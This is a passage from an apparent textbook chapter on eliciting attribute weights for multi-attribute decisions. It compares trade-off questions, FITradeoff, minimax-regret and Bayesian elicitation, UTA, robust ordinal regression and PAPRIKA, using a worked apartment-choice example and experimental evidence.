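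Some of the spread in the Tehran results may come from the 1-to-9 scale rather than from the removal of a bias. The best–worst method uses the same scale as the analytic hierarchy process, where replacing it with the balanced scale reduced the spread of the weights and made them more accurate.

In Fischer's experiments, people gave the top attribute more weight when they answered trade-off questions than when they used swing weighting or importance ratings. This suggests that swing weights may be too even, but only if the trade-off answers were closer to the truth, and those answers have biases of their own.

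### How much the choice of method matters

Paul Schoemaker and Carter Waid compared five approaches in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (1982). Seventy people evaluated imaginary college applicants on four attributes: verbal and quantitative test scores, high-school grades and extracurricular activities. The researchers found weights for each person in these ways:

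- Regression, which inferred the weights from ratings of 10 or 15 whole applicants
- Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off questions
- Saaty's pairwise comparisons
- Dividing 100 points among the attributes
- Equal weights for everything, which required no questions about weights

Each person also compared 20 pairs of applicants, saying which was better and by how much. The researchers then checked how well each set of weights predicted these judgements. The methods gave systematically different weights, but on average these predicted the judgements about equally well. The exception was equal weights, which did clearly worse. Curved scores predicted the judgements less well than straight-line scores.

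That is encouraging for the simpler methods, with two reservations. First, more is better on all four attributes, and in such cases additive scores usually agree fairly well even when the weights differ. Second, the standard was people's own quick judgements of whole applicants. If someone ignores extracurricular activities when comparing two applicants, giving them no weight will predict her choices well, even if she would give them some weight on reflection.

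Participants also rated the methods, and they trusted the easier ones more. This makes a simple method more likely to be accepted, but trust is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may trust a method because their answers never contradict each other under it. The 1991 comparison on nuclear waste sites gives some reason for caution, because the ratio and swing methods looked consistent but didn't reproduce the managers' weights.

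At the end of their internet experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed people how each method scored their three jobs, without saying which method was which, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each set of results from 1 (best) to 5. The average was 2.43 for direct rating, 2.52 for SMART, 2.54 for swing weighting and 2.76 for trade-off questions. The researchers regarded these as equal. All the methods ranked the three jobs in the same order for 56% of people, so the choice of method affected the ranking for many of the others.

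Interest in such comparisons continues. Wolny (2025) compares eight methods, including SMART with swings, direct rating, the analytic hierarchy process and the best–worst method. Rezaei's 2026 review lists behavioural testing as a task for future research.

Wolny's comparison also includes "objective" methods such as entropy weighting, which compute the weights from the data on the options, without input from the decision maker. Entropy weighting gives more weight to attributes on which the options differ more. Among the three apartments, the distance to the shops varies most in proportion, from 100 m to 500 m, so it would get the largest weight even if the decision maker had all her groceries delivered and cared little about the distance.

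## Asking only what the decision depends on

The methods so far are all meant to find one exact set of weights. But a decision maker who only has to pick an apartment doesn't need exact weights if the same apartment comes first under every set she might have. The analyst can therefore work with partial information, meaning answers that narrow the possible weights without fixing them. The analyst can stop asking questions once one option is best under all the weights that remain.

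### Turning answers into inequalities

The decision maker's ranking of the full improvements gives w_rent > w_commute > w_shops. With the scores from midvalue splitting, the apartments differ by these amounts:

- V(B) − V(A) = 0.25 × (w_rent − w_commute)
- V(C) − V(B) = 0.75 × w_commute + w_shops − 0.5 × w_rent

Since rent has more weight than the commute, B always beats A, and the ranking alone rules A out. C beats B if 0.75 × w_commute + w_shops is more than half the rent weight, which the ranking doesn't settle. The analyst asks:

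> "One apartment costs €1,050 and is 15 km from work. Another costs €1,500 and is 5 km from work. Both are 500 m from the shops. Which do you prefer?"

She takes the home 5 km from work. A rent of €1,050 scores 0.446, so the commute weight is more than 0.446 times the rent weight. The analyst then offers her two homes 15 km from work, one at €1,290 with the shops 500 m away and one at €1,500 with the shops 100 m away. She takes the one with the closer shops. A rent of €1,290 scores 0.194, so the shops weight is more than 0.194 times the rent weight.

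Her answers imply that 0.75 × w_commute + w_shops is more than 0.529 times the rent weight. C needs only half the rent weight to be the best apartment, so the analyst can stop. In the trade-off procedure she had to name her indifference values, €1,000 and €1,230. Here it was enough for the analyst to learn that they are below €1,050 and €1,290.

### The test for stopping

With more attributes and options, a computer has to do this check. To find out whether option x beats option y under all the remaining weights, it solves a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints:

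minimise Σ wᵢ × [vᵢ(xᵢ) − vᵢ(yᵢ)]

subject to Σ wᵢ = 1, every wᵢ ≥ 0, and one inequality for each answer

If the minimum is above 0, x is better than y whatever the weights are. If one option passes this test against every other option, it is the best choice.

With three attributes, the test is easy to do by hand. The weights still possible form a polygon, and the smallest and largest differences are always at its corners. After the ranking, the corners are the three sets of weights that SMARTER averages, and each later answer cuts off part of the polygon.

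| Answers so far | C's smallest lead over B | C's largest lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | −0.50 | 0.42 |
| Ranking and the €1,050 question | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| Ranking and both questions | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The program has to compare the two options under the same weights. Comparing their lowest and highest possible values isn't enough. After the ranking, A's value could be anything from 0.33 to 0.50 and B's anything from 0.33 to 0.75. These ranges overlap, although B is better than A under every set of weights that fits the ranking.

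A different linear program tests whether an option is potentially optimal, meaning that at least one set of weights fits the answers and makes the option at least as good as every rival. This test can remove options that the pairwise test leaves in. For example, it would remove A if the scores were straight-line.

### How FITradeoff works

Analysts have used partial information in this way since at least the 1970s. *A flexible elicitation procedure for additive model scale constants* (de Almeida-Filho, de Almeida and Costa, 2017) reviews several versions. In PAIRS (Salo and Hämäläinen, 1992), the decision maker gives a range for each ratio, such as "rent has between 1.5 and 3 times the weight of the commute". In RICH, from 2005, she can give an incomplete ranking, for instance by naming a few attributes that include the most important one.

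The flexible and interactive trade-off method, or FITradeoff, applies the idea to Keeney and Raiffa's own questions. De Almeida, de Almeida and colleagues (2016), in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models*, introduced it on the grounds that people find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to make two outcomes equal. It comes as a computer program and works like this:

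1. The analyst assesses the single-attribute value functions, which can be straight or curved.
2. The decision maker ranks the full improvements, which puts the weights in order.
3. The program checks which options are still potentially optimal. If only one is left, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it shows her two imaginary options. One has a middling level on some attribute, and the other has the best level on the attribute ranked just below it. Everything else is at its worst level.
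5. She picks one, and the program adds the matching inequality and goes back to step 3.

If the program starts in the middle of each range, its first question about the apartments is the one about €1,050. It would then ask her to choose between a 10 km commute with the shops 500 m away and a 15 km commute with the shops 100 m away. Given the weights from the trade-off procedure, she would choose the closer shops. A 10 km commute scores 0.417, so the shops weight must be more than 0.417 times the commute weight. This also settles the decision in favour of C.

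She can skip a question she isn't sure about, and the program shows her a different one. She can look at the remaining options at any time and stop if she is happy with them. She can also compare two real options directly, which gives one more inequality. If that comparison conflicts with an earlier answer, she chooses which of the two is right and the program drops the other (de Almeida, Frej and colleagues, 2023, *A Summary on FITradeoff Method with Methodological and Practical Developments*).

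If she keeps answering, the limits on each ratio narrow towards the exact weights, so the trade-off procedure is in effect the end point of FITradeoff. How early she can stop depends on the options. De Almeida and colleagues describe a food company that compared five suppliers on seven attributes and had to answer only two questions after the ranking to choose one, which wasn't the cheapest.

The program can also use the same inequalities to rank all the options. It runs the pairwise test on every pair, and leaves two options unranked relative to each other if either could score higher under the remaining weights.

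### How many questions it saves

The 2017 paper by de Almeida-Filho and colleagues tested the method on 23 real problems. Students on a master's course for professionals brought them from their own organisations and had two weeks to solve them. The problems had 3 to 8 attributes and 3 to 27 options.

The researchers compared the number of answers given after the ranking with two calculated figures for the trade-off procedure. The lower figure, n − 1, counts one matching answer for each weight after the first. The higher figure, 3(n − 1), adds two easy choices before each matching answer to show roughly where the indifference value lies.

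| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| FITradeoff | 4.70 | 3 |
| Trade-off procedure, n − 1 | 3.04 | 3 |
| Trade-off procedure, 3(n − 1) | 9.13 | 9 |

The most common number of answers was zero, because the ranking had already left a single option. FITradeoff needed significantly fewer answers than the higher figure, but the difference from the lower one was not significant. The higher figure may underestimate how many answers the trade-off procedure needs. In Pereira's steelworks case, the decision maker made 13 choices to find three indifference values, while the formula for that figure allows nine answers.

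One of the 23 problems took 32 answers. The researchers attributed this to options that were very close in value, which will require many answers under any method that stops early. If the decision maker had matched the shops with a 12 km commute, as in the contradictory answers discussed earlier, and the commute with a rent of €1,000, B and C would tie. The program would then keep asking for finer and finer choices until she stopped it, because no answer could separate them.

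*Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* reports a much larger test, on 14.4 million random problems with three to 15 attributes and five to 70 options. The ranking alone narrowed the options to one in only 5% of the problems, far less often than in the student problems, but to five or fewer in 81%. The table shows the share of problems that the program solved within a given number of answers. This share depends on how unequal the weights are.

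| Attributes | Top weight 1.5 times the bottom: n − 1 | Same weights: 3(n − 1) | Top weight 4 times the bottom: n − 1 | Same weights: 3(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 92% | 35% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 31% | 75% |
| 10 | 58% | 79% | 16% | 67% |
| 15 | 52% | 71% | 10% | 49% |

Beyond about 20 options, adding more made little difference, because most of the extra ones can't be the best. The number of attributes mattered more. With 15 attributes, 20 options and the more unequal weights, 42 answers were enough to solve only 45% of the problems.

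The levels in these problems were random numbers. Real options tend to involve more conflict. For example, cheap apartments are often far from work. It may therefore take more answers to separate the options. The simulated answers also followed fixed weights, whereas real people make mistakes.

### Whether the questions are easier

Both tests count answers. The same people did not also go through the trade-off procedure in either test, so neither measures effort or accuracy. The claim that FITradeoff is less demanding therefore depends mainly on the assumption that choosing is easier than matching.

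Shubatt and Yang's measure of difficulty supports this only weakly. Matching questions score 0, the hardest point on their scale. With the weights from the trade-off procedure, the question about €1,050 scores 0.06 and the one about €1,290 scores 0.13. A direct choice between B and C scores 0.11. When two options are close, the questions that separate them have to be fairly hard. The analyst could ask easier ones, about rents further from her indifference values, but the answers would be too weak to separate B from C.

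Researchers have also recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they used FITradeoff. De Almeida and colleagues review a series of these studies from their own laboratory at the Federal University of Pernambuco, mostly with students from their courses. Answering the trade-off questions took noticeable time and effort, and took more when a problem mixed numerical attributes with ones described in words. The researchers read the effort as a sign that people were taking the questions seriously. That may be right, but the method is meant to save effort, so low effort would also have counted in its favour, and it could hardly have failed this test.

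The recordings were more useful for improving the program. The developers added tables beside the bar charts after finding that people judged options equally well with either. They also let people eliminate the worst remaining option instead of picking the best, because some find that easier.

*Analysis of the cognitive aspects of the preference elicitation process* (2024) reports another experiment of this kind, in which the number of questions did not rise in proportion to the number of attributes. The paper attributes this to people trying to limit their effort. But the program stops as soon as one option is left, so the number of questions depends on the options as well as on the person.

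Nearly all of this evidence comes from people close to the method. Two of its inventors co-wrote the 2017 test, the simulation ran on software from their research centre, and the laboratory is at their university. This doesn't make the counts wrong, since anyone can check a linear program, but an independent comparison of effort and errors would be more useful than another count.

### Choosing the next question by regret

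Asking the most useful question first can further reduce the number of answers the analyst needs. De Almeida-Filho and colleagues left finding the best question order for FITradeoff to future research.

Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, look for the pair of attributes whose trade-off would eliminate the most options. They guide this search with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two attributes order the remaining options. The user can stop whenever the list is short enough. But the user must still answer each question with an exact indifference value, so this shortens the interview without making the questions easier.

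A more common approach uses regret, the value a decision maker loses by choosing one option when another was better. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define it in three steps:

1. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of y is the largest value of V(y) − V(x) under any weights that fit the answers.
2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any rival.
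3. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

After the ranking, the worst case for someone who picks C is that rent has all the weight. B is then worth 0.75 and C 0.25, a loss of 0.50. The worst case for someone who picks B is that all three weights are equal, which makes C worth 0.75 and B 0.33, a loss of 0.42.

| Apartment chosen | Maximum regret after the ranking | After the €1,050 question | After both questions |
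|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 |

A ties with B here because they are worth the same when the weights are equal, but the ranking has already ruled A out. The program would therefore recommend B at first and switch to C after one answer. She can then lose at most 0.11 by taking C, or 11% of the difference between the worst and best possible apartments. She may decide that this is good enough and skip the last question.

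To choose a question, Braziunas and Boutilier's program looks only at the recommended option and the rival that causes its maximum regret. It then asks about the unknown number that could reduce the gap between those two the most. A rough version for the apartments takes half the range of each weight and multiplies it by the difference between B and C on that attribute:

- Rent: the weight is between 0.33 and 1, and the scores differ by 0.5, which gives 0.17.
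- Commute: the weight is between 0 and 0.5, and the scores differ by 0.75, which gives 0.19.
- Shops: the weight is between 0 and 0.33, and the scores differ by 1, which gives 0.17.

The commute comes first, so the program would start with a question like the one about €1,050. In the original method, questions about weights compare an option with a gamble, so an analyst would have to replace them with trade-off questions when the outcomes are certain.

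Braziunas and Boutilier tested their rules on simulated users who were choosing either from a database of 186 apartments with eight attributes or among rental cars with 26. For the cars, most of their strategies cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Simple comparisons of a few attributes did well for about the first ten questions, but only the strategies that also included gambles over whole options reduced the regret to zero. The program updated its recommendation in about a second, which is fast enough for a real interview. The researchers left tests with people for later.

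### Allowing for wrong answers

Minimax regret treats all the remaining sets of weights alike and takes every answer as true. A Bayesian method instead gives each set of weights a probability and allows for mistaken answers. An answer makes the weights that agree with it more likely but doesn't rule out the others.

Suppose all the weights that fit the ranking are equally likely at first. C then has a 56% chance of being the best apartment, and B has a 44% chance. Suppose also that the decision maker answers 10% of choice questions wrongly. Once she says she prefers the 5 km commute to the rent of €1,050, the chance that C is best rises to 84%. It rises to 96% after she says she also prefers the closer shops to the rent of €1,290. If we assumed she made no errors, the inequalities would make it certain that C is best.

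The analyst can use the same probabilities to decide what to ask. Without further questions, choosing C would be right 56% of the time. If the analyst asks only the commute question and then picks whichever apartment is more likely to be best, the choice will be right 81% of the time, compared with 74% for the shops question alone, so the commute question is the better one to start with, as it was under the regret rule. A question is useless if C would stay ahead whatever she answered.

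These figures depend on guesses about the starting probabilities and the error rate. A fixed error rate is also unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on hard comparisons, as they did with the phone plans. A better model would make errors more likely near the indifference value, so an answer about a rent of €1,050 would count for less than an answer about €1,200.

Braziunas and Boutilier suggest combining the two approaches, using probabilities to choose the questions and regret to make the final recommendation. The decision maker then still has a guaranteed limit on how much she could lose, provided her answers are right.

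### When there are a hundred attributes

Online databases can list dozens of attributes for each house or car, too many for a person to rank. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) handle this by assuming that each person cares about only a few attributes. They showed 30 people options from three databases with 33 to 104 attributes and asked which attributes each person had considered. For each database, more than 80% named five or fewer.

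Their program first finds those few attributes. Each question shows only seven attributes of two real options, and the user either picks an option or says that none of the seven matters. With 100 attributes, this takes 15 questions. If three attributes matter to the user, at most three groups, or 21 attributes, remain. The program then splits these groups into smaller ones until it has isolated the attributes that matter, and asks for more comparisons to narrow down their weights.

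In simulations with 100 attributes, Liao and colleagues' program found the best option after 29 to 42 questions, depending on whether two or five attributes mattered. An older method called UtilityApprox needed about 1,100. Part of this gap arises because the researchers let their own program stop when one option was certain to be best, but ran UtilityApprox until it had estimated the weights almost exactly.

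The same 30 people also tried the program on a database of cars, along with a method that asks people to select the relevant attributes at the start. On average, they rated the program's way of asking 7.10 and the other method's 6.37. Eighteen preferred the car the program recommended, eight preferred the other method's car, and four saw no real difference.

The saving depends on users answering the early questions correctly. If someone says that none of the seven attributes matters, the program drops all seven for good. But the two cars are a random pair and may have nearly the same fuel economy, so a user who cares about fuel economy could easily say that it doesn't matter. This is the range problem again. Liao and colleagues assume error-free answers and leave tolerance for errors to future work, though they cite a method by Chen and Wong that allows for random mistakes when the relevant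 attributes are already known.

### What one wrong answer can do

With three attributes, too, one wrong answer to an inequality question can lead to the wrong recommendation. Suppose the analyst asks about a rent of €1,200 instead of €1,050, and the decision maker misreads the question and takes the cheaper apartment. Her answer limits the commute weight to at most 0.283 times the rent weight, when it should be 0.5 times. She then correctly prefers a rent of €1,210 to having the shops 100 m away, which limits the shops weight to at most 0.272 times the rent weight. B now beats C under all the remaining weights, so the program stops and recommends the wrong apartment.

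Her two answers don't contradict each other, so the analyst gets no warning. A method that asks fewer questions also has fewer chances to catch a mistake. A sensible precaution is to repeat the deciding question in another form before accepting the result. Here, the analyst could ask her what rent would make the apartment 15 km from work as good as the one 5 km away. If she says €1,000, her earlier choice was a slip.

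Biased answers are harder to catch than slips. Every FITradeoff question compares an attribute with the one ranked just below it. The prominence effect favours the more important attribute in choices, so it would always make the lower-ranked attributes look less valuable than they are. In the apartment example, this would help apartment B. De Almeida-Filho and colleagues assume that choices are more reliable than statements of indifference. Choices may well be less noisy, but they are subject to this bias.

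### What still has to be known

FITradeoff replaces only the matching answers for the weights, so with ten attributes the decision maker still has to name 30 midvalues. If the analyst uses straight lines instead, the inequalities change. A rent of €1,050 would score 0.5 instead of 0.446, and her answer would seem to show that the commute has more than half the weight of rent. Braziunas and Boutilier's approach is more flexible because their program can also work with upper and lower limits on the scores.

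The answers may not be enough if a new option turns up. Suppose the decision maker has settled on C when she hears of an apartment at €700, 9 km from work and 500 m from the shops. With the exact weights from the trade-off procedure, the analyst could see at once that the new apartment beats C by 0.64 to 0.57. Her two choice answers don't determine which apartment is better, so she has to answer more questions.

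If the new apartment costs €1,600, its rent falls outside the range, and de Almeida-Filho and colleagues advise starting the questions about weights again. This could happen often with FITradeoff, because it normally takes the ranges from the current options. An analyst who expects more apartments to come up can set wider ranges at the start, or keep asking questions for a while after the first decision is clear.

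The decision maker also ends up without an exchange rate between rent and commuting. If her partner asks how much more rent she would pay to live 3 km closer to work, she can give only a range, possibly a wide one.

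## Inferring values from choices between whole options

The questions in FITradeoff are about imaginary apartments that are at their worst on almost everything. Other methods use whole options, described on every attribute. These may be apartments the decision maker has visited. She ranks a few of them or picks the better one in each pair. A computer then finds additive value functions that would produce the same answers, so she never has to name a midvalue or a weight. Decision analysts call this approach preference disaggregation, because it splits overall judgements into values for separate attributes.

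### Fitting a function to a ranking

The best-known method of this kind is UTA. Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, introduced it as a way of turning a ranking into value functions by linear programming. The analyst divides each attribute's range into segments and assumes that value rises in a straight line within each one. For the apartments, two segments each for rent and commute and one for the shops leave five unknown amounts of value:

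- r₁ for cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,050
- r₂ for cutting it from €1,050 to €600
- c₁ for shortening the commute from 15 km to 10 km
- c₂ for shortening it from 10 km to 5 km
- s for moving the shops from 500 m to 100 m

None of them can be negative, and they add up to 1. The weight of rent is r₁ + r₂, so the program finds the scores and the weights together.

Suppose the decision maker has visited the three apartments and ranks C first, B second and A third. B's rent of €790 is 58% of the way along the second rent segment, and its 12 km commute is 60% of the way along the first commute segment. Its value is therefore r₁ + 0.58r₂ + 0.6c₁. In the same way, A's value is r₁ + 0.11r₂ + c₁ + 0.2c₂. Her preference for B over A becomes this constraint:

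0.47r₂ − 0.4c₁ − 0.2c₂ + e₁ ≥ 0.001

The 0.001 makes B strictly better than A. The error term e₁, which can't be negative, is the amount by which a function fails to put B ahead. Her preference for C over B gives a second constraint with its own error term:

−0.4r₁ − 0.58r₂ + 0.4c₁ + c₂ + s + e₂ ≥ 0.001

The program finds the five amounts that minimize e₁ + e₂. Here both errors can be zero, so at least one additive function reproduces her ranking exactly.

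The original method attaches errors to options instead of comparisons. This works for a ranking, which can't contradict itself, but not for a series of separate choices, which can contradict each other. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando therefore use one error term per comparison in *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*.

Suppose she also compares two apartments that are both 200 m from the shops, and prefers one at €1,000 and 9 km to one at €790 and 12 km. This reverses her preference for B over A, so no additive function fits both answers. The program sets the two sides equal in value, which leaves each constraint short by 0.001 and gives a total error of 0.002. The total error can therefore be small even when two answers directly contradict each other.

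### Why many functions fit

Two comparisons can't determine five unknowns. All the functions below rank C first, B second and A third without any error. The last column gives the value of the new apartment, D, which costs €700 and is 9 km from work and 500 m from the shops.

| Function | Rent weight | Commute weight | Shops weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the commute | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
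| Ignores the shops | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Close to the trade-off procedure | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Steepest minimum slope | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

More comparisons would rule out some of these functions, but infinitely many usually remain (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*). An analyst who wants a single function needs a rule for choosing it. A common variant of UTA finds several extreme functions and averages them. Dias and colleagues instead pick the function whose flattest segment is as steep as possible, which keeps the program from giving any attribute zero weight. The last row of the table shows the result.

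Such a rule can determine which apartment ranks first. The steepest-minimum rule makes the weights more equal and puts C well ahead of D, whereas the weights from the trade-off procedure put D first. Her ranking of A, B and C gives no reason to prefer either result.

Dias and colleagues tested their rule on potential car buyers in Portugal. Applied to the same answers, it reduced the average gap between a person's largest and smallest weights from 0.59 to 0.33. They then compared the functions with each person's ranking of six vehicles, which came from a second task in the same interview that used midvalue splitting and trade-off questions. They measured the size of the error for each pair of vehicles that a function put in the wrong order, and averaged this over all 15 pairs. The rule cut the average from 0.097 to 0.044. This is good evidence that extreme functions represent car buyers badly,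 but a rule that evens out weights would misrepresent someone who really cares about little except rent.

### What holds in every function

Robust ordinal regression keeps every additive value function that fits the answers instead of choosing one. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) use these functions to define two kinds of preference. One option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. The computer can check each pair with a linear program like the one FITradeoff uses, except that the shapes of the single-attribute value functions can vary as well as the weights.

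Suppose two more apartments come on the market along with D, both 200 m from the shops. E costs €780 and is 12 km from work, and F costs €1,000 and is 9 km from work. Keeping the five segments, the program can settle six of the twelve pairs that include a newcomer:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Settled by dominance | D over A, D over B, E over B, F over A |
| Settled by her ranking | E over A, E over F |
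| Not settled | B and F, C and D, C and E, C and F, D and E, D and F |

Her preference for B over A shows that a rent cut from €1,000 to €790 is worth more to her than 3 km of commuting. E offers a slightly larger cut for the same 3 km, and E and F are equally far from the shops, so E beats F. We can infer this even though she has never seen either apartment and neither dominates the other.

The ranking is consistent with D being ahead of C by as much as 0.30 or behind by nearly 1. An analyst who reported only the function with the steepest minimum slope would show C ahead by 0.22, and the decision maker could not tell that this margin came mostly from the rule for choosing the function.

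As Greco and colleagues explain, each new comparison that dominance hasn't already settled adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, so the two rankings gradually converge. But she may end up with several apartments that the method can't separate. She can then compare two of them directly or look more closely at each.

### Choices on two attributes at a time

Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler invented PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives") and sell it through their software company, 1000minds. The method also infers values from choices, but between much simpler options. According to the company's *What is the PAPRIKA method?*, each question offers two imaginary options that differ on only two attributes, and the person treats everything else as equal.

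The analyst first divides each attribute into a few levels. A question about rent and commute might be:

> "Which would you prefer, an apartment that costs €1,000 and is 15 km from work, or one that costs €1,500 and is 7 km from work?"

The decision maker prefers paying €1,000 in rent with a 15 km commute to paying €1,500 with a 7 km commute, so the lower rent is worth more to her than the shorter commute. She also prefers a 7 km commute with the shops 500 m away to a 15 km commute with the shops 100 m away, so the shorter commute is worth more to her than the closer shops. It follows that the lower rent is worth more to her than the closer shops, so the program drops the question comparing those two.

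With four attributes at three levels each, there are 54 possible trade-off questions on two attributes, and with four levels each there are 216. 1000minds says that a problem of about this size takes only 25 questions on average, and that most people need less than ten minutes. The program stops when every question on two attributes has been answered or can be inferred from earlier answers, and then uses linear programming to calculate the values of the levels. If the user wants more precision, she can go on to questions with three or more attributes.

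FITradeoff would often stop sooner, because it only has to find the best of the available options. PAPRIKA's extra questions are more useful when the options keep changing. For example, a hospital could use the same values to prioritise thousands of patients.

As with FITradeoff, asking fewer questions leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. 1000minds suggests answering some questions again as a check.

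The company also argues that questions with all the attributes at once lead people to ignore some of them or to pick whichever option is better on the most important one, and that its own questions are far less prone to both problems. Its questions plausibly make people less likely to ignore attributes, because it is hard to overlook one out of two. The claim about the second problem is doubtful, because people showed this prominence effect when choosing between road safety programmes that differed on only two attributes.

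### Using the time a choice takes

Someone who picks one option over another after two seconds probably has a stronger preference than someone who takes a minute. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this assumption. Comparing ten outcomes in pairs takes 45 questions, but comparing the strengths of all the preferences between them would take 4,950. The method uses only the 45 questions and infers the strengths from the response times.

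In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on 30 students at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Each student made 30 choices between pairs drawn from ten real mobile phone contracts. The contracts differed on six attributes, including the monthly fee, the data allowance and the initial deposit, and each contract in a pair was better than the other on at least one attribute. An eye tracker recorded how long the student looked at each attribute.

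The researchers' model starts with all additive functions of a certain form equally likely, then uses three kinds of evidence to make some more likely than others:

- The student should more often choose the contract with the higher value.
- The choice should be faster when the two values are further apart.
- The time spent looking at an attribute should depend on how much value separates the contracts on that attribute.

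To measure accuracy, the researchers held back a fifth of each student's choices, six at a time, and predicted them from the rest. A model that used only the choices predicted about 74% of the held-back choices correctly. The best version of the researchers' model predicted 82%, a relative gain of about 11%, or about half a choice out of six. The difference was statistically significant, but this was the best of nine versions. The average gain across the nine was about 6%, and one version did slightly worse than the choices-only model on one of the two measures of accuracy.

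Part of the gain may come from a weak comparison model. Both models calculate the probability of choosing x over y as

e^V(x) / (e^V(x) + e^V(y))

where values run from 0 to 1. Even if x is the best possible contract and y the worst, this gives x only a 73% chance. For C and B, with values of 0.57 and 0.50, it gives C a 52% chance. The formula therefore treats each choice as little better than a coin toss, so a model with no other evidence learns slowly. On five of the eight comparisons that Jiang and colleagues report separately, the model based on choices alone was right less than half the time. A formula that trusted the choices more might have narrowed the gap.

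The evidence from eye movements is also hard to interpret. The researchers expected people to spend less time on an attribute when it separated two contracts clearly. But they also took long looks as a sign of importance, noting that students spent an average of 4.4 seconds on the monthly fee and 1.4 on the deposit. An important attribute usually separates options by more value, so the first assumption implies shorter looks at it and the second implies longer ones.

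Response time has better independent support. In the phone-plan experiment, where one plan was always cheaper, people also took longer over the harder comparisons. Recording response times needs no special equipment, though a long pause may only mean that the decision maker reread the question.

### Are whole options easier to judge?

Supporters of these methods say that comparing whole options takes less effort than answering questions about weights. The comparisons are also more familiar, since people choose between apartments, cars and phone contracts in everyday life.

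Hardly anyone has measured the effort, however. Jiang and colleagues list 18 earlier experiments in which real people used methods for choices with several attributes, and only two set out to compare interaction times. In 2017, Ciomek and colleagues had 101 students in Poznań rank ten phone packages, and compared strategies for choosing the next UTA question by how long the session took and how firmly it settled the ranking. In 2023, Gehrlein and colleagues measured time, effort and the quality of the result, with and without support from UTA, among 115 users of the Polkadot blockchain who were choosing validators, the operators who confirm its transactions. The second experiment is the stronger test because its participants faced a choice from their own lives and some made it without help. But neither experiment included trade-off questions, so they cannot show that questions about whole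 options are easier.

The Portuguese study included both approaches. In face-to-face interviews, 128 people answered 14 questions, each asking them to choose among three cars that differed in price, range, fuel cost and emissions. They all then answered 12 midvalue questions and three trade-off questions, so the two approaches needed almost the same number of answers. The researchers didn't ask which approach felt easier.

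The choices were less consistent than one might expect from such a familiar task. The researchers excluded eight people who picked a car that another car in the same question dominated. Of the remaining 120, only 43 gave answers that an additive function could fit exactly. Nearly all the others contradicted themselves directly by preferring one car to another in one question and reversing that preference later.

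In one of these reversals, 15% of people switched between a €27,000 car and a €24,000 car that appeared together in two questions. They chose the €27,000 car when the third car cost much more, and the €24,000 car when the €27,000 car was the most expensive of the three. They seem to have switched because they were avoiding the highest price on the page. Showing the cars in pairs would remove this effect, since no third car could change the comparison.

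Fitting the choices also didn't guarantee agreement with the second task. The functions fitted by each version of the program reproduced a person's whole ranking of the six vehicles in at most five of 120 cases. The researchers treated that ranking as close to the person's real preferences, because people had thought about each attribute and could change the order if they disagreed. This is reasonable, but people might also have learned something between the two tasks.

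### Fischer's comparison of whole and separate judgements

Whole-option methods can't distinguish a person who overlooks an attribute from one who doesn't care about it. If the decision maker never notices how far the shops are, UTA can fit her choices by giving distance to the shops a weight of 0. A trade-off question about that distance would at least make her think about it.

Early research suggested that people judging whole options often rely on only a few attributes, and that their random errors grow as the number of attributes rises. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, reviewed these studies and then tested whether judging attributes separately and adding up the results would help.

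In Fischer's first experiment, students evaluated imaginary cars with three or nine attributes. They rated each whole car from 0 to 100, and also said how many dollars more or less it was worth than an average car. Later they evaluated the attributes separately, giving scores and importance weights in one method and dollar amounts in the other. The table shows how far apart the ratings and the dollar values were for the median student, after Fischer converted both to a scale from 0 to 100.

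| | Three attributes | Nine attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whole cars | 10 | 9 |
| Judging attributes separately | 4 | 6 |

Separate judgements of the attributes agreed better than judgements of whole cars, as Fischer expected. But this may be partly because adding up many small judgements tends to cancel out random errors, and because the students had already judged all the whole cars before they started on the attributes. Agreement between the whole judgements did not get worse with nine attributes, but the analysis included only five students, so the experiment is weak evidence either way about the effect of more attributes.

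His second experiment supports using whole options, at least when there are few attributes. Ten students rated 27 job offers that combined three salaries, three cities and three types of work. A sum of separate effects for the three attributes explained 99.2% of the systematic variation in the ratings. For the median student, the ratings differed by 7 points out of 100 from ratings built up one attribute at a time. That is only slightly more than the average difference of 6 points between a student's two ratings of the same offer.

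Agreement doesn't show which kind of judgement is more accurate. Fischer cites two earlier experiments that could test accuracy because the right answers were known. In both, adding up separate judgements was slightly more accurate than judging whole options.

Unlike importance ratings, whole options show the decision maker actual rents and distances, so she doesn't have to imagine what "important" refers to. This may be why weights inferred from whole options did better in the experiments on ranges and on splitting attributes.

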